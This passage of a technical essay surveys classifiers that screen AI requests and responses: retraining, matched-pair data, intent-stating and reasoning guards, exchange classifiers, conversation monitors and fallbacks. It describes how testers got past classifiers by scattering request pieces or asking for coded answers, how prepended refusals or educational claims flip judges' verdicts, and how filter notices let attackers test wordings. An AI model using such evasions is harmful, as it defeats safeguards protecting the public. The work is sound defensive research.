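| Harmful requests in three wordings | 99% | 38.3% | 36.3% | 59% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 91% | 1.3% | 29.6% | 44% |
| The same, with harm-word requests and distillation | 90% | 0.8% | 13.3% | 48% |

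The side effects were larger for Llama Guard 3 than for Qwen3Guard. Even with every repair, Llama Guard 3 flagged 13% of XSTest's harmless prompts, about eight times its original rate. But the harm-word requests and the distillation term raised its average recall on the outside sets instead of lowering it, as they had for Qwen3Guard.

### Retraining compared with a lower threshold

Lowering the threshold of the released Qwen3Guard also catches more indirect requests. The comparison with retraining depends on which requests the operator cares about:

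| Guard | False-positive rate, WildChat | Answered indirect requests caught | XSTest harmless prompts flagged | Average recall, 24 outside sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 1% | 24% | 0.4% | 44% |
| As released | 2% | 45% | 1.6% | 53% |
| As released | 5% | 62% | 8.0% | 62% |
| As released | 10% | 68% | 11.2% | 65% |
| Retrained, both labels in three wordings | 1% | 89% | 9.4% | 55% |
| Retrained, with harm-word requests and distillation | 1% | 88% | 4.8% | 52% |

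On indirect requests like those in the training data, tuning works much less well than retraining. Even with ten times as many false alarms, the released guard catches only 68% of these requests, while the retrained versions catch 88% or 89%. Karne writes in an appendix that the released guard catches up at a false-alarm rate between 5% and 10%, but the measurements don't support this.

Retraining helped less on the outside sets. There, the released guard at a 2% false-positive rate does about as well as the retrained guards at 1%, and it raises fewer false alarms on XSTest. For disguises unlike the ones in training, retraining therefore helped about as much as doubling the allowed false-positive rate. At the same 2% rate, the guard retrained with harm-word requests and distillation still catches more of the outside prompts than the released guard (60% compared with 53%). An operator can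 both retrain a guard and lower its threshold.

### HaloGuard's matched pairs

Matched pairs keep the topic and vocabulary fixed and change the purpose, whereas Karne kept the purpose fixed and varied the wording. The probe remedy in *The Illusion of Intent* uses such pairs on a small scale. *HaloGuard 1.0*, a July 2026 report by the company Astroware AI and an Indian university, describes a much larger effort.

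The developers wrote a set of rules that divides harmful requests into 2,416 narrow subcategories. A language model then generated harmful prompts and harmless counterparts for each subcategory. For example, a request for help with arson has a counterpart about fire investigation that also mentions accelerants and pour patterns. Each counterpart takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as legal, historical, journalistic or forensic. The source data contains about 156,000 counterparts, and the final training and test data contains 1.26 million prompts, 35% of which are harmful.

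Both prompts in a pair go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the guard could recognise a test prompt's topic from having trained on the other prompt in the pair, and the test would no longer measure whether the guard can tell their purposes apart.

If the harmless prompt in each matched pair always looks like legal or historical research, the classifier can learn to treat a research framing as a sign of harmlessness. A harmful request disguised as research could then get past it. The developers therefore added role-play, claims of authority, educational pretexts and other disguises to both harmful and harmless prompts. About 74,000 records in the source data have such a disguise, but the published counts don't show whether each disguise is equally common under both labels.

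In an early version of the project, the developers translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, leaving no harmless examples in those languages. The guard then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence, because it had learned to associate non-Latin script with harm. The developers then translated the harmless counterparts too.

HaloGuard comes in two small sizes. On seven public benchmarks, the smaller one averaged an F1 of 90.9% and the larger one about 92%, compared with 87.0% for PolyGuard-Qwen, the best of the other guards in the comparison. The smaller HaloGuard flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones.

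These figures come from the developers and provide little evidence of how much the pairs contributed. The main results compare HaloGuard with other guards that differ from it in many ways, not with a HaloGuard trained without pairs. The training data also borrowed style and examples from the training portions of several benchmarks, including WildGuard's and ToxicChat's, and HaloGuard's lead was largest on the test portions of those two. Training on similar data can't fully explain the lead, because WildGuard was trained on the same source and still scored seven points lower than HaloGuard on the WildGuard test.

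In the developers' multilingual test, the smaller guard flagged 22.1% of harmless English prompts, five times its rate on the seven benchmarks. It flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indian languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. The developers attribute these higher rates to those languages having the smallest shares of harmful training prompts. But in their own breakdown, the shares were even smaller for European languages and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the guard did far better. Training on both harmful and harmless prompts in every language was evidently not enough to prevent frequent false alarms.

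### Making the classifier state the intent

A classifier that outputs only "safe" or "harmful" can be right for the wrong reason. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to write a sentence about what the user wants before giving a verdict.

The AIMS dataset contains 1,275 prompts whose intent is hard to read, about a thousandth as many prompts as HaloGuard's dataset. To find them, the researchers scored the prompts in WildGuard's training data with three small classifiers and kept those with an average probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students then wrote a one-sentence intent for each prompt and judged whether it was harmful. Their instructions were to describe the underlying goal, leave out the disguise, and assume nothing that the text did not support.

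A Llama model with 8 billion parameters had an F1 of 75.0% on two validation sets after ordinary fine-tuning to give both an intent and a label. The same model trained on labels alone had an F1 of 66.8%. Asking the model to reason step by step, without any training, gave at most 68.7%.

The best results came from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries 16 answers to each prompt and training strengthens the ones with higher rewards. The reward was a product:

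R = R_format · R_label · R_length · R_intent

A wrong label makes R_label zero and wipes out the whole reward. R_intent is 1, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on how well the stated intent matches the human one in the opinion of another language model, Gemma 3 27B. A correct label with a half-right intent therefore earns half the reward. For comparison, Ferrao and colleagues trained a version that also had to state an intent but earned rewards only for the format and the label. The F1 scores on five benchmarks were:

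| | WildGuardTest | XSTest | Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for label only | 87.1% | 90.4% | 83.3% | 68.5% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Reward for label and intent | 86.3% | 95.8% | 80.8% | 74.3% | 80.9% | 83.6% |
| WildGuard, for comparison | 88.8% | 94.5% | 80.9% | 65.2% | 72.4% | 80.4% |

The intent reward raised the average score by 1.8 points, with nearly all of the gain coming from XSTest and ToxicChat. The score fell slightly on WildGuardTest, which contains many adversarial prompts, so the higher average is not good evidence that the classifier detects more disguised harmful requests. Much of the benefit may come from fewer false alarms, which fits Ferrao and colleagues' finding that this method was especially good at clearing harmless prompts with alarming words.

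Another method in the study, preference training, teaches the model to prefer the human-written intent to a wrong one it generated. Its best version improved average F1 from 79.2% to 81.2%, but that was one of ten runs, chosen by its validation score, and the ten averaged 79.5%. Differences of a point or two between methods could easily disappear if the experiment were repeated.

To separate the effect of the new labels from that of the intents, the researchers trained classifiers on the same prompts with the same procedure, using reasoning written by a larger model. Average F1 was 80.0% with WildGuard's original labels, 81.1% with the students' labels, and 82.2% with the students' labels and intents. Careful relabelling helped about as much as adding the intents.

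A model can state a request's intent and still misread it. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's statement of intent often repeated the cover story. When a prompt posed as a professor's lecture, the model described it as a lecture and labeled it "safe". In the opposite error, one model accurately described a harmless question as asking about instructions for illegal activities but flagged it anyway, apparently because of the words in its own description. Depending on the dataset, the versions trained by preference or by reinforcement also misclassified 27% to 34% of the prompts that the fine-tuned model got wrong.

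Unlike a bare score, the stated intent at least gives a reviewer something to check, but it takes time to write. The version with the best average took 25 milliseconds per prompt, compared with about 5 for the version with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Whose reading of the intent

All of these methods depend on someone judging the purpose of each training text. The students who annotated AIMS had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They also disagreed with WildGuard's original label on more than a quarter of the prompts. Both figures come from prompts chosen because they were hard, so agreement on ordinary traffic would be higher, but the hard prompts are the ones that matter for disguised requests.

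One prompt was written as a civil engineer's question about demolishing a huge old structure. The students labelled it harmful, but all the models treated it as a request for a demolition guide. Ferrao and colleagues concede that the models' reading isn't obviously wrong.

Disputed labels also make it harder to measure how well a guard works. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors against their own rules and decided that the benchmark was wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the false alarms. This cut the smaller guard's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Some of these decisions are easy to accept, such as treating a request for a plan for world domination as a joke, but others are debatable. For example, the developers count a question in Spanish about how to "stalk" someone's Facebook photos as harmless because looking at public photos is legal, so a guard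 trained on their rules will let that question through.

Better labels would not cover framings that are missing from the training data. HaloGuard's developers approved more than 60 patterns of disguise for training. Each pattern covers far more texts than a keyword does, but the list has the same weakness as a keyword list, because a sender can think of a disguise that isn't on it. In Karne's study, the two versions of Qwen3Guard that raised few false alarms on indirect wording still missed 64% and 77% of the persuasive prompts. Adding persuasive requests to the training data would probably help with those, provided the developer also added equally persuasive harmless requests.

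## Giving the classifier more than the request

Retraining improves how a classifier uses the text of a request, but it doesn't give the classifier more information. An operator can do that by letting the classifier also read the model's response, the rest of the conversation or the account's history. The operator can also have the classifier reason before it gives a verdict. These changes use more computing power, take more time or reduce users' privacy, and some of them create new ways to fool the classifier.

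### The response

The indirect request for a doctor's note asks what such a note would normally say. The model might list the usual parts, such as a date and a signature, or it might write a complete note stating that a doctor examined the employee on Monday. Only the second response is a forgery, but a classifier that reads only the request gives both the same score. The response alone isn't enough either, since a receptionist could get the same note for a real patient. The request shows that this note is false because the employee never saw a doctor.

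The exchange classifier in Constitutional Classifiers++ reads both the prompt and the model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues designed it after paid testers found two ways past Anthropic's older pair of classifiers, which read prompts and answers separately. Some testers scattered the pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model answer in coded or figurative language, which looked harmless without the prompt. Such disguises also tend to make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack that combined both methods, and to 32% under another.

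The testers then attacked several designs with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A bypass counted as serious if, for more than five of the eight questions, the answers scored at least half as high on a grading rubric as those from a model without safeguards.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious bypasses | Production requests refused |
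|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The counts are small. At the older design's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced only about four bypasses, so finding two is weak evidence on its own. The three newer designs together had 8 bypasses in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. This is stronger evidence, although the questions and rewards changed between tests. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found attacks on the third design that worked for all the questions.

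Human effort is also becoming a less useful measure of how hard a classifier is to bypass. Anthropic later built an automated attack system and ran it on eight questions against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. In all 24 combinations, the system matched or beat the best human submission, and it took one or two days instead of weeks or months.

The refusal figures in the table include correct refusals, so they aren't false-positive rates, but they do limit how high those rates could be. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so a system that refuses 0.05% of requests can't be refusing much more than 0.05% of the harmless ones. This is far below the 1% that Karne allowed each guard, but Anthropic's classifier looks only for a narrow group of weapons, and few ordinary requests are about anything similar.

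In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured the 0.38% figure for the first version of the system on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the same design, with its threshold set on WildChat, refused only 0.073% of production requests. Most of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore came from something other than reading the prompt and response together.

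The cost fell because a probe now does most of the work. It checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The final score combines the logits of the two:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Averaging logits in this way stopped more attacks than either detector did alone, whereas almost none of Karne's pairs beat the best single guard. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier made less similar errors than two classifiers did. They also trained the probe and the classifier for the same narrow task, so neither was a weak detector that used up the false alarms allowed for the pair.

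Checking a response as the model writes it complicates training. The label covers the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token, and many harmful responses begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving the harmless opening a low score. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at token t by

w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ e^(z_k/τ)

where z_t is the smoothed logit at that token, the sum runs over all tokens k, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 1 and two tokens whose logits are −3 and 2, the weights are 0.7% and 99.3%. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weights put nearly the whole loss on any token that scored high, which matters because a single flag cuts off the response.

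### Responses that merely sound safe

A classifier can react to the style of a response, just as it can to the style of a request. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this on 300 harmful responses and 300 refusals. They added a fixed piece of text before or after each response and left the response unchanged. Eight automatic judges, which saw both the request and the response, then gave their verdicts again.

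The table shows how often an addition changed a correct "unsafe" verdict on a harmful reply. The last row shows how often a judge's verdicts varied when it got the same input repeatedly.

| | GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | GPT-4o-mini, stricter instructions | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal in front | 19.9% | 1.7% | 8.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
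| Claim of an educational setting | 1.0% | 0.0% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Ethical commentary | 4.8% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Variation on repeated input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The first row extends Feng and colleagues' finding about refusal phrases to newer judges. Most judges' verdicts hardly changed, and the two judges whose verdicts did change had different weaknesses. An operator can't fix this by asking the judge several times, because Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict in all three repeats on 11.9% of the harmful replies when the reply included a claim that the setting was educational.

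Two of the additions in the table make a new claim, so they arguably change more than style. Additions that only changed the tone had a smaller effect, reversing 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. The effects also depended on the subject. Claiming an educational setting reversed a third of Llama Guard 4's verdicts on disinformation but none on malware, perhaps because code is harder to mistake for teaching material.

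For GPT-4o-mini, rewriting the instructions alone removed most of the problem. Under the general instructions, a refusal followed by harmful detail already counted as unsafe. The stricter instructions told the judge to ignore tone and framing and grade only the usable harmful content.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A guard that writes out its reasoning before it chooses a verdict has a chance to combine the two facts in the indirect request for a doctor's note and conclude that any note would be false.

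*Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) tests how much this helps by training the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data, WildGuardMix, with and without written reasoning. The reasoning came from a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The F1 scores below are averages over ordinary safety benchmarks and over two tests with policies that were not in the training data.

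| Training data | Reasons before verdict | Safety benchmarks | New policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | No | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| Full reasoning | Yes | 84.1% | 87.8% |
| One sentence of reasoning | Yes | 84.1% | 85.4% |
| Half with reasoning, half without | Yes | 84.6% | 86.8% |
| Half with reasoning, half without | No | 84.7% | 85.5% |

Reasoning added about one point on the safety benchmarks. The last two rows show the same guard with and without written reasoning before its verdict, and it did equally well on those benchmarks either way. So the guard seems to have benefited from training with explanations, and an operator whose policy stays the same could skip the reasoning when running it.

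Reasoning helped more when the policy changed. Most of that gain came from CoSA, a test whose policies cover settings where the usual rules don't apply, such as slurs in a game. F1 rose from 81.8% to 88.2% on CoSA, but by only half a point on the other test. Cutting the reasoning from an average of 300 tokens to 15 kept only part of the gain, but it shortens the user's wait because a guard generates tokens one at a time.

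The training method has a weakness when requests are disguised. DeepSeek-R1 received each text with a label assumed to be correct and had to explain that label. If an annotator had missed a disguise and mislabeled the text, the guard would learn a plausible argument for the wrong verdict.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, try to keep the reasoning without the wait. Their guard, LR-Guard, learns from Arbiter, which writes the best case for a harmless reading of the prompt, then the best case for a harmful one, and then compares them. LR-Guard replaces this text with 32 learned placeholder tokens, 8 for each reading and 16 for the comparison. The model processes all of them in a single pass. Training pushes its internal state at each stage towards Arbiter's by minimising

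Σ [1 − cos(h_i, z_i)]

where h_i summarises Arbiter's state at stage i, z_i summarises LR-Guard's, and the cosine is 1 when the two point the same way.

LR-Guard was 19 times as fast as Arbiter on single prompts and 11 times as fast on batches of 50. It also had the higher F1 in six of nine combinations of training and test data, usually by about a point or less. The choice of training data mattered much more. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, LR-Guard scored 83.7% after training on similar data and 69.3% after training on WildGuardMix.

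A reviewer can ask LR-Guard to reconstruct its reasoning as text. But the model writes this text after the verdict and learned to write it by imitating Arbiter, so the explanation may not give the actual reason for the verdict.

### The whole conversation

A question about what a doctor's note says looks different if the same person wrote, ten messages earlier, that he had spent Monday at the beach. A classifier that reads the whole conversation can therefore tell some senders apart even when their latest messages are identical.

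The question put to the classifier matters as well as how much it reads. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares monitors given one message from the assistant with monitors given the whole transcript. One version of the instructions has the monitor judge the purpose of the tasks, and another has it judge the assistant's latest action. In the example, the latest action is only a description of a doctor's note, while the purpose is forgery.

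Longer conversations also give a guard more chances to make a mistake. If it checks each message separately, wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and makes errors independently, it will flag at least one message in about 18% (1 − 0.99^20) of harmless 20-message conversations.

In Anthropic's newest method, the model that answers the user also assesses the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then writes whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with a one-sentence explanation. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive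 rate of 1%.

The stronger classifier is also a language model working from instructions, so the 78% measures agreement, not recall. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 60 of 100 harmful conversations. Self-assessment would catch about 47 of those 60, plus anywhere from none to all of the other 40, so its recall could be between 47% and 87%. If the false-positive rate was also measured against the stronger classifier, some of the false positives may be real misuse that the stronger classifier missed. Zhang and colleagues do report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not found. Anthropic reported all these results about its own product.

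The model has already processed the conversation when the assessment begins, so the assessment adds little computation. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bangladeshi news report, gives figures of about ten tokens per check and under 2% more computing power. It gives about 24% for an earlier Anthropic safeguard, but Cunningham and colleagues' final design had already cut that overhead by more than nine-tenths. The newspaper also describes a test that left some examples of fraud and cyberattacks out of Anthropic's training data. Claude still detected 90% of those threats, which suggests that self-assessment depends less on a list of known harms than many classifiers do.

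The same model answers the request and judges it, so a cover story that misled it the first time could mislead it again. Karne's probes missed most of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, apparently because Gemma itself represented them as fairly harmless. Claude has an advantage over those probes because it can reread its own response and has to answer a direct question about safety, but that doesn't rule out the same mistake. The overall 78% doesn't show whether Claude repeats its mistakes, since it mixes conversations in which Claude refused with those in which it complied. Anthropic could separate the two, because each assessment records whether Claude refused.

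According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, self-assessment has run on a large part of Claude's traffic since June. It passes flagged conversations on for investigation and leaves blocking to other safeguards, so the sender of a disguised request already has the answer by the time anyone investigates. Later action against the account can prevent the next request, which helps more against a long campaign than against someone who needs a single answer.

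### The sender

Information about the sender can separate people who send exactly the same text. If q is the share of a text's senders who mean harm, a further fact about the sender changes the odds:

odds(harm | text, fact) = odds(harm | text) · P(fact | harmful sender) / P(fact | harmless sender)

Suppose q is 3% for a question about doctor's notes, and 20% of the harmful senders but only 0.5% of the harmless ones have asked for forged documents before. For an account with that history, the odds of harm are 40 times higher, and the chance of harm rises to 55%. Suppose also that 20% of the harmless senders but only 1% of the harmful ones have verified accounts at a clinic. The chance of harm for a verified account is then about 0.15%. These invented figures show how a threshold that works badly for all senders together can work well when they are separated into groups.

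A new account has no history to check, and a person can spread a task over several accounts. Verification is harder to fake but depends on who does the checking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Other business customers can use its abilities through a security product, which allows one permitted use without giving them full access to the model.

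Anthropic has also trusted people it had not checked well. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological weapons classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for. Exempting these platforms from the filter made the company's protection there only as good as the vendors' checks, though this doesn't show that any contractor sought help with biological weapons.

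Verified access also favours people backed by an institution. The students in the cyber defence competition that Campbell and colleagues studied all had a legitimate purpose, but an independent researcher or a student without such a programme may find it hard to prove one. Without that proof, they stay with the stricter classifier even if their work is harmless.

The privacy objection applies to every user, because a provider has to keep and examine conversations to build a history. Fable users must accept that Anthropic retains their data for 30 days. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a guide for consumers, objects that conversations with Claude are not private from the company. Mistakes could have serious consequences outside the service. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* describes a case in September in which Anthropic gave a customer's messages to the police, and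 a woman in Florida now faces up to 15 years in prison under a law on written threats.

A provider can reduce the intrusion without ending it. For models that operate a computer, Anthropic's *Our Approach to Understanding and Addressing AI Harms* mentions hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises interactions and then summarises the summaries. This lets reviewers look for patterns of misuse without reading every conversation, though a machine still processes all of them.

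### Milder consequences

More evidence makes the classifier's score more accurate. An operator can also reduce the harm from a wrong score with a milder response than blocking, such as passing the request to a less capable model. Under the cost rule, a less harmful false alarm justifies a lower threshold.

Let a be the cost of sending a harmless request to the weaker model, and b the harm done when the weaker model answers a harmful one. With a calibrated probability of harm p, the fallback costs (1 − p) · a + p · b on average. Letting the request through costs p · C_FN, so the fallback is cheaper when

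p > a / (a + C_FN − b).

Blocking costs (1 − p) · C_FP and is cheaper than the fallback when

p > (C_FP − a) / (C_FP − a + b).

Suppose that blocking a harmless request has a loss of 1 and missing a harmful one has a loss of 99. Sending a request to the weaker model has a loss of 0.1 if the request is harmless (a) and 9 if it is harmful (b). If blocking is the only option, the operator should block when the probability of harm is above 0.01. With the fallback, the operator should use the weaker model from about 0.001 and block only above about 0.09, so fewer requests are refused and more get some protection.

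This changes whether some of Karne's looser thresholds are worth using. In the earlier example, raising WildGuard's false-positive rate from 1% to 10% produced about 220 false alarms for each extra catch. If every flagged request is blocked, the higher rate is worthwhile only when a miss is more than 220 times as bad as blocking a harmless request. If flagged requests go to the weaker model instead, and this is a tenth as bad for harmless users as a block and does a tenth of the harm of a miss, then a miss needs to be only about 24 times as bad.

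The calculation depends on b. A weaker model can forge a doctor's note about as well as a stronger one, so falling back to a weaker model would do almost nothing to stop the employee. A fallback makes more sense for a task that only the strongest models can do, such as finding a difficult software vulnerability.

In 2025, Anthropic let users continue with the less risky Sonnet 4 when Claude Sonnet 4.5's filters interrupted their conversations, according to CyberScoop. It relied more heavily on this kind of fallback with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends that choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that users should compare losing Fable in 5% of sessions with not having it at all, since Anthropic would not have released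 it unguarded. The argument is reasonable for the average user, but a biologist probably loses the better model in far more than 5% of sessions, and for the work where it would help most.

Telling users about the fallback has a drawback too, because the notice shows harmful senders the classifier's verdict, which they can use to test new wordings. The attack program that Xin and colleagues tested succeeded far more often once it could check its attempts against the filter. A silent fallback withholds that information, but it also hides mistakes from the users they affect. Anthropic's original plan for Fable had this problem, and Understanding AI reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considered any model that secretly gives its users weaker answers to be misaligned.
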